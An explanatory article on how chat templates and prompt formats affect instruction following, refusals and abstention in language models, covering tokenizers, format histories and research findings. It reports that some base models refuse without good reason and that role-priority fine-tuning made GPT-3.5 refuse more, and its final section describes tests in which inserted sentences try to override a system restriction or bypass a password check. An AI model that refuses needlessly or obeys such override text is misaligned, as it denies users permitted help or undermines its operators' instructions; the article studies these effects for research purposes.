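# Chat-template sensitivity: how prompt format affects instruction following, refusals and "unknown" answers in language models

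## How a conversation is turned into text for the model

Chat-template sensitivity is the tendency of a language model to respond differently when the same request is formatted differently. Developers train chat assistants on conversations in which fixed markers separate the messages and show who is speaking. The chat template is the rule that inserts those markers. Anyone who runs such a model can leave the markers out or use those of another model. The model will still respond, but its response may ramble, follow the instruction less well, or be no worse at all. Evidence is mixed on the stronger claim that a model is more likely to refuse, or to answer that it does not know, when the expected markers are missing. Most of that evidence comes from small open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because users of hosted services cannot normally change the template.

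### Tokens, base models and instruct models

A language model works on numbers, so a program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens (whole words, pieces of words, punctuation, line breaks) and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model uses the sequence so far to compute the probability of each vocabulary entry being the next token. The software that runs the model picks one entry, appends it and repeats the step until it picks a token that marks the end or the text reaches its maximum length. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used library of model software, describes as the "critical insight" about chat that a chat model continues a sequence of tokens, as any other language model of this type does.

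A language model is first trained to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained on instructions. Lambert (2026) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a deadline in a law on internet gambling and the calendar properties of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which was further trained on instructions, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops. A base model may not answer a question at all. After "What is the capital of France?" it might well ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy, since questions often come in lists.

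An instruct model is a base model that has had this further training. The first stage is usually supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of an instruction and a good reply. The developer writes each pair out as one sequence, markers included, and adjusts the model so that it gives the tokens of the reply a higher probability. Lambert notes that the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the same as in pretraining except for a mask over the prompt. For a conversation of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, it is

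loss = −Σₜ mₜ · log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where mₜ is 1 for a token in the reply and 0 for a token in the prompt. (In pretraining mₜ is 1 throughout.) The model pays no penalty for failing to predict the user's question, but the question and the markers around it stay in the input, and every prediction in the reply depends on them. The token that ends the reply normally counts toward the loss as well, and from it the model learns where to stop. With conversations of several turns developers differ. Some count only the last reply, while others count every reply and mask only the user's turns.

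The change does not take much data. In an exercise by Lambert, readers train OLMo 2 1B, a base model with about one billion parameters, on No Robots, a set of human-written examples. Before this training, the model's output wanders, echoes the question and contains garbled role markers. After several hundred steps, it gives short answers to the same questions and stops at the end token. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, about 10,000 such examples were enough for state-of-the-art results, but Lambert now estimates that an excellent general model needs around a million prompts. Later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, keep the same format.

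### The chat template and its parts

An application stores a chat as a list of messages, each with a role and content. The traditional roles are system, user and assistant. The model cannot take a list as input, so the chat template turns the list into one string of tokens. In most open-weight releases, the template is a short program in Jinja, a language for text templates.

The template that Lambert works through is typical. It writes a beginning-of-sequence token, then checks that user and assistant messages alternate and raises an error if they don't. It writes each message as a start marker, the name of the role, a line break, the content and an end marker. Applications can also have the template end by opening an assistant message and leaving it empty.

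A delimiter is any marker that separates messages or roles, and a role marker is a delimiter that shows who is speaking. Some delimiters are plain characters. Others are special tokens, which are vocabulary entries that the developer reserves for structure and that typed text normally does not produce. A base model usually has only a few special tokens, for the beginning and end of a sequence and for padding, so the developers of an instruct model often add more.

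The system message holds standing directions, such as the current date or a request to talk like a pirate, and normally comes first. It is easy to confuse with the template, but the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains that a new system message changes the instruction, while a new template can change the boundaries around every message.

The empty assistant message at the end of the prompt makes a reply the most likely continuation. Without it, Hugging Face warns, the model may continue the user's message instead. Some formats have no marker for the start of an assistant message, so the marker that closes the user's message serves this purpose. Hugging Face gives Llama as an example, which is correct for Meta's Llama 2 but not for Llama 3. According to Meta's instructions, a Llama 3 prompt always ends with the assistant's header. An application can also write the first words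 of the reply itself, which is called prefilling. For instance, starting the reply with an opening brace makes the model more likely to answer in the data format JSON.

### One question in four formats

The table below describes in words what the model receives in each format when a user asks "What is the capital of France?" with no system message. The Qwen3 row uses ChatML, OpenAI's early chat format, as it appears in Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us*. The Llama 3 row follows Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, and the third row follows Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mixtral-8x7B*. The plain format is a variant of one in Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* (2023), a blog post that introduced the company's template system.

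| Format | What the model receives, in order | Special tokens | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatML (Qwen3) | Start-of-message token, the word "user", line break, question, end-of-message token, line break, start-of-message token, the word "assistant", line break | Start and end of message | Role names, line breaks |
| Llama 3 headers | Beginning-of-text token, header-start token, the word "user", header-end token, line breaks, question, end-of-turn token, header-start token, the word "assistant", header-end token, line breaks | Beginning of text, start and end of header, end of turn | Role names, line breaks |
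| Mistral (Mixtral 8x7B) | Beginning-of-string token, the letters INST in square brackets, question, the same letters in brackets with a slash before them | Beginning of string; an end-of-string token follows each reply | Both INST markers |
| Plain User / Assistant | The word "User", colon, question, line break, the word "Assistant", colon | None, unless the tokenizer adds a beginning token | Everything |

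Only the tokenizer's vocabulary shows whether a marker is a special token. Mistral AI describes the INST markers in the Mistral row as "regular strings", which the tokenizer breaks up like any other text. They look like special tokens, however, and Meta lists the same markers under "Special Tokens" in the *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page for Llama 2. Because Mistral's markers are ordinary text, a user who types them into a message gives the model much the same tokens as the template would. Typing the word "user" in the Llama 3 format has no such effect, because the header tokens on either side of it are missing.

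The plain format is correct for a model that learned from plain labels, and the ChatML version of the question would be a mistake for that model. Hugging Face's post shows a "User" and "Bot" format and two formats with more elaborate markers, and Hugging Face notes that at least one active model used each of them.

### How the formats multiplied

OpenAI published ChatML in March 2023, together with the ChatGPT API. Rickard observed that day in *ChatML and the ChatGPT API* that the API did not yet expose the format to users. But according to Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)*, OpenAI had already trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on special tokens that mark off the parts of the prompt.

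Developers of open-weight models did not settle on ChatML. Llama 2 enclosed the user's messages in INST markers and the system message in a second pair. Mistral's first instruct model also used INST markers, but Zephyr, which Hugging Face researchers fine-tuned from the same Mistral 7B base model, gave each speaker a separate role marker, so the two models needed different prompts. Meta then replaced INST with headers in Llama 3 and renamed the header and end-of-turn tokens in Llama 4, as the Llama 4 page of Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* shows. The Llama 3 and Llama 4 formats look almost alike to a human reader, but Llama 4 was trained with different markers.

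By October 2023 Hugging Face, whose website hosts most of these models, regarded the variety of formats as a serious source of bugs. At best, users found the right format in the model card, the document that accompanies a release, and then had to code it by hand. The company's library offered some help, but it attached the formatting code to a whole class of models, so every LLaMA checkpoint received the same format whatever its developers had used in training. Hugging Face called using the wrong format a "silent error" because the program does not crash but the model performs worse, and the cause is difficult to trace.

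The remedy was to store a template with each tokenizer. The tokenizer already recorded how to prepare text for a particular model, and users already downloaded it with the model. Hugging Face also considered a single standard but concluded that it was too late, because several important models had already been trained on incompatible formats. It recommended ChatML for new models.

### The developers' warnings

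Developers insist that users follow the prompt format. Mistral AI writes that the format for Mixtral 8x7B, its open-weight model, "must be strictly respected", since the model will otherwise generate "sub-optimal outputs". Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3* says the Llama 3 conversation format "has to be exactly reproduced for effective use", and adds that the base models have no prompt format. In *Model Cards and Prompt Formats*, Meta asks developers to "closely follow the formats", including line breaks. OpenAI writes in its notes to harmony, the format of its open-weight gpt-oss models, that gpt-oss should not be used without harmony, "as it will not work correctly".

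These instructions deserve weight because they come from the people who trained the models, but they are weak evidence about what goes wrong. None of them includes a measurement or mentions refusals or "unknown" answers, and "sub-optimal" could mean anything from a stray line break to nonsense. Raschka is more specific and lists typical symptoms: the model echoes the user, writes both sides of the conversation, leaks role markers, ignores the system message or stops in the wrong place. In all of these, the model fails to take the assistant's turn properly. Raschka also says that a model can still answer under a mismatched format, especially when the request is simple, which is hard to reconcile with the strictest reading of OpenAI's sentence.

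### Reasoning markers and the models of 2026

Early templates marked little more than who was speaking. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer and call outside tools, such as a weather service, so the template has to mark those parts too. In the harmony format, every assistant message belongs to the analysis channel, the commentary channel (which includes certain tool calls) or the final answer channel. Part of this setup is written in ordinary English in the system message. In OpenAI's example, one line sets the reasoning level to high and another lists the valid channels.

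Google replaced its markers for Gemma 4, its 2026 family of open-weight models. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* specifies new tokens for the start and end of a turn, a token in the system message that switches reasoning on, a pair that encloses the reasoning, and six tokens for tools. Before each new user turn, the application must also remove the reasoning from the model's previous turn, but it must keep the reasoning if the model is in the middle of a series of tool calls. An application that breaks this rule can give the model a history unlike those it was trained on, even if every delimiter is correct.

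Turning reasoning off can also require markers. The larger Gemma 4 models sometimes open a reasoning section without being asked to, so Google adds an empty one to the assistant's opening for the 12B, 26B and 31B versions, but not for the two smallest. The correct prompt for a plain question therefore depends on model size, even within a single family. Hugging Face's Qwen3 example has a similar empty block after the assistant's opening, which the table above omits. Reasoning sections also affect prefilling, where an application supplies the first words of the answer. Hugging Face explains that the template then closes the reasoning section before generation starts, so the model cannot continue inside it.

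Some developers no longer rely on a stored template. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) released its V4 models on 24 April, and the V4-Pro model card offers no Jinja template. Instead, it provides Python scripts that encode the messages, with a separate field for reasoning, and parse the model's output. DeepSeek did the same with the V4-Flash version of 31 July. Software that relies on finding a template beside the tokenizer needs its own code for these models, and the developers of vLLM, a popular program for serving open-weight models, have written some. Mistral Small 4 keeps its template but makes it stricter. According to vLLM's *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603*, the template accepts only "none" or "high" as the reasoning effort and raises an exception for any other value, which makes this mistake easy to notice but doesn't guard against others.

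### Who has to apply the template

Most users of language models never see the template. When a customer of a hosted service sends a list of messages, the provider's software applies the template. Customers can usually write a system message, but Lambert points out that OpenAI and other providers place higher-level instructions above it, which they may or may not reveal. Many people who run open-weight models don't have to handle the template either. OpenAI tells users of gpt-oss that they don't need to worry about harmony if they go through an interface or a provider such as Hugging Face, Ollama or vLLM.

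The risk falls mainly on engineers who build their own software to run a model, developers who fine-tune one, and researchers who test many models with a single script, because they handle the string themselves. A uniform prompt can match one model's training format and violate another's, even though researchers may choose it to make the comparison fair. Researchers who vary the template on purpose need access to the raw token sequence. They have it with open-weight models, but usually only the provider can run such experiments on a hosted model.

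## What counts as a non-conforming prompt

A prompt conforms to a model's template if its token IDs are the ones that the developer's training software would have produced for the messages that the user means to send. Any other prompt is non-conforming, however it looks on a screen, because the model receives only the token IDs.

Outsiders rarely see T, so they have to go by the template that comes with the model, which is usually a good guide but can contain mistakes. In *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a user of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b points out differences, mostly in tool calling, between the model's template file and the format OpenAI published. If the published format is the one OpenAI trained on, a prompt can follow the file exactly and still not conform to T.

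### The deviations, from largest to smallest

The largest deviation is to send the request with no delimiters. This is normal for a base model, and Meta describes prompting the Llama 2 base model "without special tags". But the chat version of Llama 2 was trained with delimiters between question and reply, and a bare request omits them.

A prompt in another model's template has some structure, but the wrong one. If the tokenizer has no entry for the template's markers, it splits them into ordinary tokens, so a marker that is a single token for one model becomes a series of punctuation and letters for another. Which markers are foreign depends on the model. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026), a paper on generating synthetic data, lists the formats of five small instruct models, and all five are different. DeepSeek-7B-Chat has the plainest format, with only "User:" and "Assistant:" as markers,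 which would be non-conforming for Llama 3.1 8B.

A prompt can also keep the boundaries between messages but omit the role markers. In ChatML, for instance, the question might directly follow the start-of-message token, without the word "user" between them. Swapping one role for another changes m but not T, so its effects don't come from a broken template. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), for example, placed identical content under different roles to see when models flag errors in it, and used each open-weight model's native template throughout.

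Start and end tokens are harder to judge. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports no consistent practice among open models on the beginning-of-sequence token. In its own experiment, models performed about equally well whether or not they were pretrained with the token. But that result compares training choices, and a prompt without the token is still non-conforming if every training sequence began with it. A prompt can also have a duplicate start token if the template writes one and the tokenizer adds another, which according to Hugging Face hurts performance.

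Leaving out the opening of the assistant's turn removes only a few tokens, at the point where the reply should begin. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a real case with Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. For security reasons, vLLM passed on only those settings that the model's template function explicitly declared. The setting that adds the assistant's opening was not among them, so vLLM dropped it without an error message. The prompt ended after the user's message, and the model carried on the conversation in plain text when it should have called a tool. Successful tool calls on a standard test rose from 218 to about 1,000 after three fixes, of which this was the most important. (Another fix dealt with an empty message that the software had turned into a list, so that the brackets and quotation marks of the list ended up in the prompt.)

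Special-token markers copied from a web page into a prompt look complete to a human reader, but the tokenizer's settings determine whether each marker becomes its special token or several ordinary ones. Users can also type ordinary-text markers such as INST, so the Llama 2 dialog rules reproduced by Mintlify, a documentation host, forbid the special tags inside a message.

The smallest deviations are stray or missing spaces and line breaks. Meta's instructions for the Llama 2 chat models, which mr96 quotes in *Prompt format* on Hugging Face's forum, require the tags, the start and end tokens, and the whitespace and line breaks between them. Meta also advises developers to strip spaces from the ends of messages to avoid double spaces, since the template adds its own.

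### One bracket, two numbers

Even a developer who types every space correctly can produce the wrong tokens. hamel.dev's *Tokenization Gotchas* shows this with the opening of a Llama 2 prompt, a beginning-of-string token followed by INST in square brackets. Hugging Face's template system joins the pieces as text and then tokenizes the whole string. Axolotl, a program for fine-tuning models, tokenizes each piece separately and then joins the lists of numbers. The results differ in one place:

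| What a reader sees | Text joined first | Token lists joined |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning-of-string marker | 1 | 1 |
| Opening square bracket | 29961 | 518 |
| The letters INST | 25580 | 25580 |
| Closing square bracket | 29962 | 29962 |

The vocabulary has two entries for the opening bracket, one for a bracket after a space and one for a bracket directly after other text. When the tokenizer processes the bracketed marker on its own, it treats the string as if it began with a space and produces token ID 518. When the marker follows the beginning-of-string token in a longer string, it produces 29961 instead. Both IDs decode to the same bracket when converted individually, but decoding the whole list shows an easily missed space after the beginning-of-string marker in the second version.

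A copy of Meta's reference code on Mintlify encodes each turn as a separate string and has the tokenizer add the start token, which suggests that the version with 518 conforms. If Meta prepared its training data in the same way, the non-conforming prompt in this example came from the template system that Hugging Face built to prevent such errors. hamel.dev did not measure how much the difference affects the model.

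A second example on the same page involves a ChatML model. The training software encoded a line break and the start-of-message token separately and kept both. An inference server joined the same text before encoding it and lost the line break, even though the string contained it. hamel.dev recommends decoding the final token IDs back into text just before they go to the model. That would expose the lost line break, but the two Llama 2 brackets are safer to compare by token ID.

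### Wording and layout inside the user's message

A prompt still conforms to the chat template when the user varies the formatting inside a message. The user can write "Question" or "QUESTION", use a colon or a dash, or mark options with A or I, and the template wraps around any of these. The effect of such variations is a related problem that researchers were studying before chat templates became common.

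Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, built a tool called FormatSpread to measure this sensitivity. A small grammar generates equivalent layouts by varying the separators, spacing, capitals and numbering around fixed labels. For a set of layouts p₁, p₂ and so on, the measure is

spread = maxᵢ accuracy(pᵢ) − minᵢ accuracy(pᵢ)

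On 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten random layouts per task, the median spread in accuracy was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. In a task on classifying stereotypes, replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. No layout was best for every model. Switching layouts reversed the ranking of LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B by at least two points about 14% of the time.

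These figures are not evidence about chat templates, because FormatSpread does not vary role markers or special tokens. The LLaMA-2 models in the study were base models, which have no chat template. GPT-3.5 has one, but OpenAI's servers applied it whatever the layout. GPT-3.5's median spread across 320 layouts was 6.4 points and its maximum was 56, so a chat model can be very sensitive to layout even when its template is intact.

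Newer and larger models are much steadier. Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, compared ways of reducing the sensitivity on eight open-weight models with up to nine billion parameters, and also tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 on ten of the tasks. On those ten, the average spread was 16.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B, against 4.5 for DeepSeek V3 and 3.2 for GPT-4.1. Single tasks still moved the two larger models by eight to ten points. A majority vote over several layouts cut GPT-4.1's average to 1.8. (The method is called "template ensembles", and readers should beware of the name: "template" in this literature usually means the layout of a question.)

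In the same comparison, light fine-tuning on varied layouts raised accuracy but significantly reduced the spread in accuracy across layouts in only one of the eight models, so a little training on several formats does not guarantee that a model becomes insensitive to format. For Gemma 2 9B, accuracy varied about ten times as much across layouts when the model had to write out its answer as when the researchers compared the probabilities of the permitted answers. Some of what looks like lost ability may therefore be a change in how the model phrases its reply.

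By 2026 the effect was hard to find on some tests. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) gave models questions from the American law school admission test with no added prompt, with an expert persona or with a constrained answer format. Frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, scored between 97% and 99% in all of these conditions. Scores this high leave little room for a difference, but they fit the trend. These results don't show how the same models would respond to a broken template. Outsiders could test that on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model also in the study, but not on GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

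### Hard cases

Labels such as "Question" and "Answer" inside a correct user turn are content, so the prompt conforms. lm-evaluation-harness, a program for testing language models, has one documented setting for arranging the question and its options and another for adding the chat template around them. Seleznyov and colleagues' prompt for GPT-4.1 is a more extreme example. Its system message gives the task, and its single user message contains two solved examples, each labelled "Sentence" and "Answer", followed by a third sentence with the answer left blank. The prompt reads like text for a base model to complete, but it conforms because every delimiter is in place.

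A conforming prompt of this kind can still work badly. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) used a tool-selection prompt that ends with the cue "tool:", so that the next token should be the answer. When the researchers put the prompt in a chat turn, models tended to repeat the cue before answering, and software that allowed only the names of permitted tools blocked that first token. Sending the prompt as raw text reduced the problem, although the models' documentation describes only chat use. The chat template was right for the model but didn't suit the way the task read the answer. A comparison that scores only the first token could easily confuse this problem with using the wrong template for the model.

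The definition is hardest to apply to default content, which is text that a template inserts in addition to delimiters. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (2024) reproduces three templates that do this. Qwen2.5's adds a system message that introduces the model as Qwen, Llama 3.1's adds a knowledge cutoff and a date, and Qwen3's adds an empty reasoning block. A prompt without Qwen2.5's default message has correct delimiters, but the template would not have produced it. Whether it conforms depends on whether the training data included conversations with no system message, which only the developer knows. It is safest for experimenters to hold default content fixed and report it, because removing it along with the delimiters changes the instructions as well as the format.

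Instruct models can also be fragile when the template is correct. *One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) added trivial demands to ordinary questions, such as a ban on commas or on the word "the". Seven instruct models gave answers that were 14% to 48% less comprehensive, while base models showed no systematic loss. These demands are extra instructions rather than template faults or layout changes, so a weakness found in instruct models and absent from base models need not come from the delimiters.

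### The argument in four premises

The claim that non-conforming prompts raise the rate of refusals and "unknown" answers rests on a chain of reasoning that its supporters seldom spell out:

1. A model learns to follow instructions under one format.
2. A non-conforming prompt falls outside that condition.
3. Outside it, the model follows instructions less well.
4. The failure shows up as more refusals and "unknown" answers.

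The first premise has good support because, as Lambert notes, every stage of training after pretraining relies on the chat format. It would fail for a base model that already followed instructions well, or for a developer who trained on many formats at once. The particular markers may also matter less than having some separation between instruction and reply. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama base model and found that plain question-and-answer labels preserved the skill under study, but joining the instruction and reply with nothing between them led to incoherent output.

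Premise 2 may not hold, although it looks true by definition, because a model learns from far more than its chat data. Hugging Face calls a wrong format a "distribution shift", meaning that the input no longer resembles the training data. However, pretraining text contains interviews, exam papers and web pages that document other models' formats, so a prompt with "Question" and "Answer" labels may differ from the chat data but closely resemble other training text. Evidence that a developer's instruction data included the non-conforming format would count directly against the premise. So would evidence that a model responds to a slightly wrong prompt, such as one with the other Llama 2 bracket, exactly as it does to a correct one, because being "outside" the training data would then make little practical difference.

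The third premise is an empirical claim about how well a trained skill carries over. To test it, a researcher has to give one model the same messages with different delimiters and score the answers in a way that does not depend on format. Equal or better results without the template, across several models and kinds of task, would be evidence against the premise. Such results on only a few easy questions would not be, because a base model can answer some of those too.

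Premise 4 is the weakest because it does not follow from the other three. Developers teach models to refuse harmful requests, and often to admit ignorance, in the same format as the rest of their training. If a missing template weakens the effect of that training, refusals could just as well become rarer. The premise requires the further assumption that a model tends to decline when its input is unfamiliar. The Kimi K2 case does not fit that assumption, because the model kept writing when the assistant's opening was missing. The premise is false wherever rambling or echoing increases but refusals and abstentions do not.

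A test can also easily appear to confirm premise 4 by accident. If a scoring program labels every answer it cannot parse as "unknown", a rise in unusable answers will look like a rise in abstention. Some refusals and abstentions are also correct, such as when a request is harmful or the material given does not contain the answer. A fair test needs to use harmless requests and answerable questions, and to count refusals, abstentions and unusable answers separately.

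## How training ties instruction following to the delimiters

Developers fine-tune an instruct model on sequences in which the markers hardly vary, so the model learns to follow instructions under one format. A skill learned under one format can still work under others, so this fact about training doesn't show how much instruction following depends on the markers.

### What the training objective fixes

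Let x be the content of a conversation so far, y the assistant's reply and T the chat template, so that T(x) is the token sequence the model receives. The model gives the reply a probability p(y | T(x)). In this notation, the fine-tuning loss described earlier, averaged over n examples, is

loss = −(1/n) Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | T(xⱼ))

When a user sends the same content in another format, T′, the reply depends on p(y | T′(x)), which this loss does not include. Two models could therefore have the same loss and reply equally well under T, even if one of them answers under T′ and the other rambles.

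In practice the model uses the same parameters for both formats, so training on one also changes the other. A small step of gradient descent on one example, with step size η, changes the log-probability of the same reply under T′ by approximately

η · ∇log p(y | T(x)) · ∇log p(y | T′(x))

Each ∇ term is a gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises that log-probability fastest. If the two gradients nearly coincide, as one would expect when T′ differs from T by a single space, this step raises the reply's log-probability almost as much under T′ as under T. If they are perpendicular, the step has no effect under T′, and if they point in opposite directions, it makes the reply less likely under T′. The amount that carries over has to be measured by experiment, because comparing the text of the two templates doesn't show how much the gradients overlap.

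The training data also don't determine which part of the prompt the model learns to respond to. Every example contains the markers, a request and a helpful reply, so the model can reduce its loss by linking helpful replies to the markers, to text that looks like a request, or to both. Removing the markers would greatly weaken instruction following if the model relied on them, but only slightly if it relied on the request.

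### What a base model can already do

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two base models, Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B, on 1,030 replies without the requests that prompted them. The training format kept the role markers but left the user's turn empty. The researchers then gave the models real instructions in the same format, and a language model judged their answers against those of models fine-tuned on the full request-reply pairs. A 50% win rate would mean equal quality. Llama 2 won 43.3% of the comparisons after training on replies alone, compared with 2.4% for its base version. OLMo won 43.7%, compared with 4.7% for its base version.

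Fine-tuning therefore doesn't have to teach a model which answer belongs to which question. Base models can already do much of this matching, and the main thing they lack is the tendency to reply at all. In a separate test, the Llama 2 base model gave the right reply to an instruction a higher probability than a good reply to some other instruction in 80.4% of cases, compared with 77.4% for the fine-tuned version.

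The markers may supply that tendency, since they were the only context the replies had in training, or the training may have made replies more likely in any context. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because Hewitt and colleagues always tested the models in the training format. It does show that the wording of the markers hardly matters. When they replaced "user" and "assistant" with the letters A and B, the win rate for Llama 2 was still 41.8%.

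Instruction following also spread easily to new content. Llama 2 fine-tuned only on writing poems from their titles won 22.9% of its comparisons on general instructions, and the version fine-tuned on school mathematics won 23.7%. The exception was the version fine-tuned on chess, which won 2.1% because it answered nearly everything with a chess game. In the notation above, this is generalization to new x with T held fixed, so it gives no direct information about a new T.

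The same researchers got the Llama 2 base model to follow instructions without fine-tuning. They combined its predictions with three hand-written rules: make ending the reply more likely as it gets longer, penalize repeated words, and change the probabilities of 15 tokens. This version won 24.4% of comparisons. The rules made "I", "We" and "should" less likely because base models used these words to refuse without good reason. False refusals therefore need not come from chat training, although the researchers could not rule out that Llama 2 had seen instruction data in pretraining.

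### Some boundary or one particular boundary

*Broken Tokens?* used training ablations to test whether a model needs markers to learn this behaviour. The paper studies unusual tokenizations, such as words split into single characters. Instruct models handle these fairly well, but base models produce garbled text with words like "Yoou" and "haviin". To find the source of this robustness, the researchers fine-tuned the Llama 3.2 1B base model in several ways and gave each version instructions split into characters. One measure was a spelling score, the share of output words that are among the 10,000 most common in English.

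The spelling score was 0.786 with an ordinary chat template, but only 0.0698 for the version with nothing between instruction and reply in either training or testing. Neither using plain question-and-answer labels nor counting the instruction toward the loss did serious harm. Another version kept the chat template but replaced each instruction with the first part of the reply, leaving the rest in the assistant's turn. It scored only 0.181, so markers were not enough when the text on either side was one continuous passage.

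According to the researchers, the model mistakes the split words for misspellings. The base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B could both repeat such words correctly (90.8% and 92.0%), but they scored 48.2% and 55.8% at telling them from real misspellings, where guessing would score 50%. A base model continues the apparent mistakes as it would any other style. An instruct model has learned that a reply doesn't have to match the style of the request, and the boundary marks where the style can change.

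These results are good evidence that training needs some boundary, and the success of the plain labels shows that it does not have to be a special token. The researchers tested each version only in the format it had learned, so the results do not show whether a trained model would accept a different boundary. The choice of markers is arbitrary before training but may matter a great deal afterwards. The very low score for the version without a template comes from a test that used split-up words and a model with one billion parameters. The same model might write normally when given normal text.

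Older work on plain-text formats comes closer to testing a mismatch. *Unnatural Instructions* (2022) fine-tuned a model on examples that all shared the layout and style of one dataset, and found that it relied too much on that format. Adding rephrased versions of the instructions raised the score by 12.1 points on a set of hard reasoning tasks and by 8.7 on a set of simple language tasks, but lowered it on the dataset whose format the examples had copied. Varied formats still helped when the researchers controlled for the number of examples. *Exploring Format Consistency for Instruction Tuning* (2023) also notes that fine-tuned models may have difficulty with instructions in an unseen format. Neither paper varied role markers, but the results support the idea that a model can come to depend on features that were constant in its training.

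### What the markers call up

An experiment with an almost empty prompt gives the most direct evidence that role markers trigger learned behaviour. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 instruct models only the part of the template that comes before the user's message, which is the user's header. The prompt contained no question or topic. The models wrote a plausible user request and then produced the token that ends a message. The researchers then put each request into a complete prompt to get an answer.

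Repeating this produced four million requests with answers. In the set from the 70B model, more than half of the requests asked for information, and others asked for creative writing, advice, planning or help with mathematics. An automatic safety check flagged less than 1% of the data as potentially harmful. After fine-tuning on the requests and answers, the Llama 3 8B base model beat Meta's instruct version on one standard test of chat quality, though Meta had trained that version with over ten million examples.

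It is puzzling that this works, because developers usually exclude the user's turn from the loss. Xu and colleagues report that the method produces good requests even then. They suggest that models retain an implicit memory of the instructions in their training data, but they do not settle the question. One possible explanation is that models use the same parameters to answer requests and to predict them, so learning to answer requests in a certain context may also make a model better at predicting them there.

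Llama 3's training data are private, so the *Magpie* researchers could not compare the generated requests with the originals. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, used OLMo 2, whose training data are public. They gave the 13B model the beginning of the template, then searched its post-training data for the example closest in meaning to each output. Some matches were nearly identical. In one, the model reproduced an arithmetic question and its worked solution but changed most of the answer options.

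They also ran a control without the user marker. The average similarity to the nearest training example was 0.857 with only the start token as a prompt and 0.892 with the user marker added. The marker moves the output toward the post-training data, as the *Magpie* explanation predicts. But the difference is modest, and its size is hard to interpret because texts on similar topics tend to score high on such measures. Barbero and colleagues also note that developers increasingly include this kind of data in earlier stages of training, which would weaken its connection to the markers.

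Role markers do not fully control the output even when they are correct. When *Magpie* extended its method to conversations of several turns, the model sometimes failed to write as the user, especially the 8B version. *Magpie* added a system message to reinforce that role.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B with a method that breaks both models' internal activity into a shared list of features, each standing roughly for one concept. Of the features that only the chat model used, 40% were active mainly on template tokens.

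To test whether this activity matters, they ran the later layers of the chat model on the base model's activity, keeping the chat model's own activity only at the template tokens. The resulting predictions were at least as close to the chat model's as when they added the more chat-specific half of the features at every token. Adding those features had closed 50% of the gap near the start of the reply, where base and chat models differ most. Minder and colleagues conclude that much of the chat behaviour is concentrated in the template tokens, but a significant part lies elsewhere. They examined one middle layer of a small model, so the proportions could be quite different in a large one.

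All of this evidence concerns prompts that contain the markers. It supports the first premise, since the markers clearly influence the output, but it doesn't show that instruction following disappears without them. A bare question might activate some of the same features through its content.

### Whether role markers teach authority

A role marker is also supposed to show whose words count as instructions. Developers want the system message to take priority over the user's message when the two conflict, and they don't want the model to follow instructions in text it should only process, such as a passage to translate. If training ties this behaviour to the delimiters, the model should treat the same sentence differently under a different role marker.

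In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) first tested GPT-3.5 with a system message telling it to refuse certain requests and an added sentence telling it to ignore that restriction. The added sentence should have more effect in the system message than in the user's message. It did in the original model, which refused 74% of the time when the sentence was in the system message and 100% when it was in the user's. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on data designed to teach the priority of system messages, it refused 99.2% and 99.8% of the time, respectively. The template was correct throughout, but the training made the model refuse more and distinguish less between roles.

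The main experiments used Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned on about 2,300 harmless but ambiguous examples built from 50 system instructions. In one example, the system message asks whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user's message is "What if humans could live forever?" The correct response is to classify the question, not answer it. In the test, the system message told the model to check a password, and the user's message tried to get around the check. Because the training data contained no attacks, the model could not succeed by memorizing what attacks look like.

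Fine-tuning helped a great deal, but partly for the wrong reasons. The models had learned two shortcuts:

- **Type of task.** The model treated certain kinds of request as instructions wherever they appeared. It obeyed a user's request to check some grammar, for instance, because the training data contained similar tasks in the system message. When the researchers exchanged the contents of the system and user messages, the output remained largely the same.
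- **Closeness to the start.** The model gave priority to whatever came first. In one test, putting a few general sentences before the main system instruction reduced accuracy from 100% to below 50%. Inserting blank tokens, or changing only the position numbers, had a similar effect that grew with distance.

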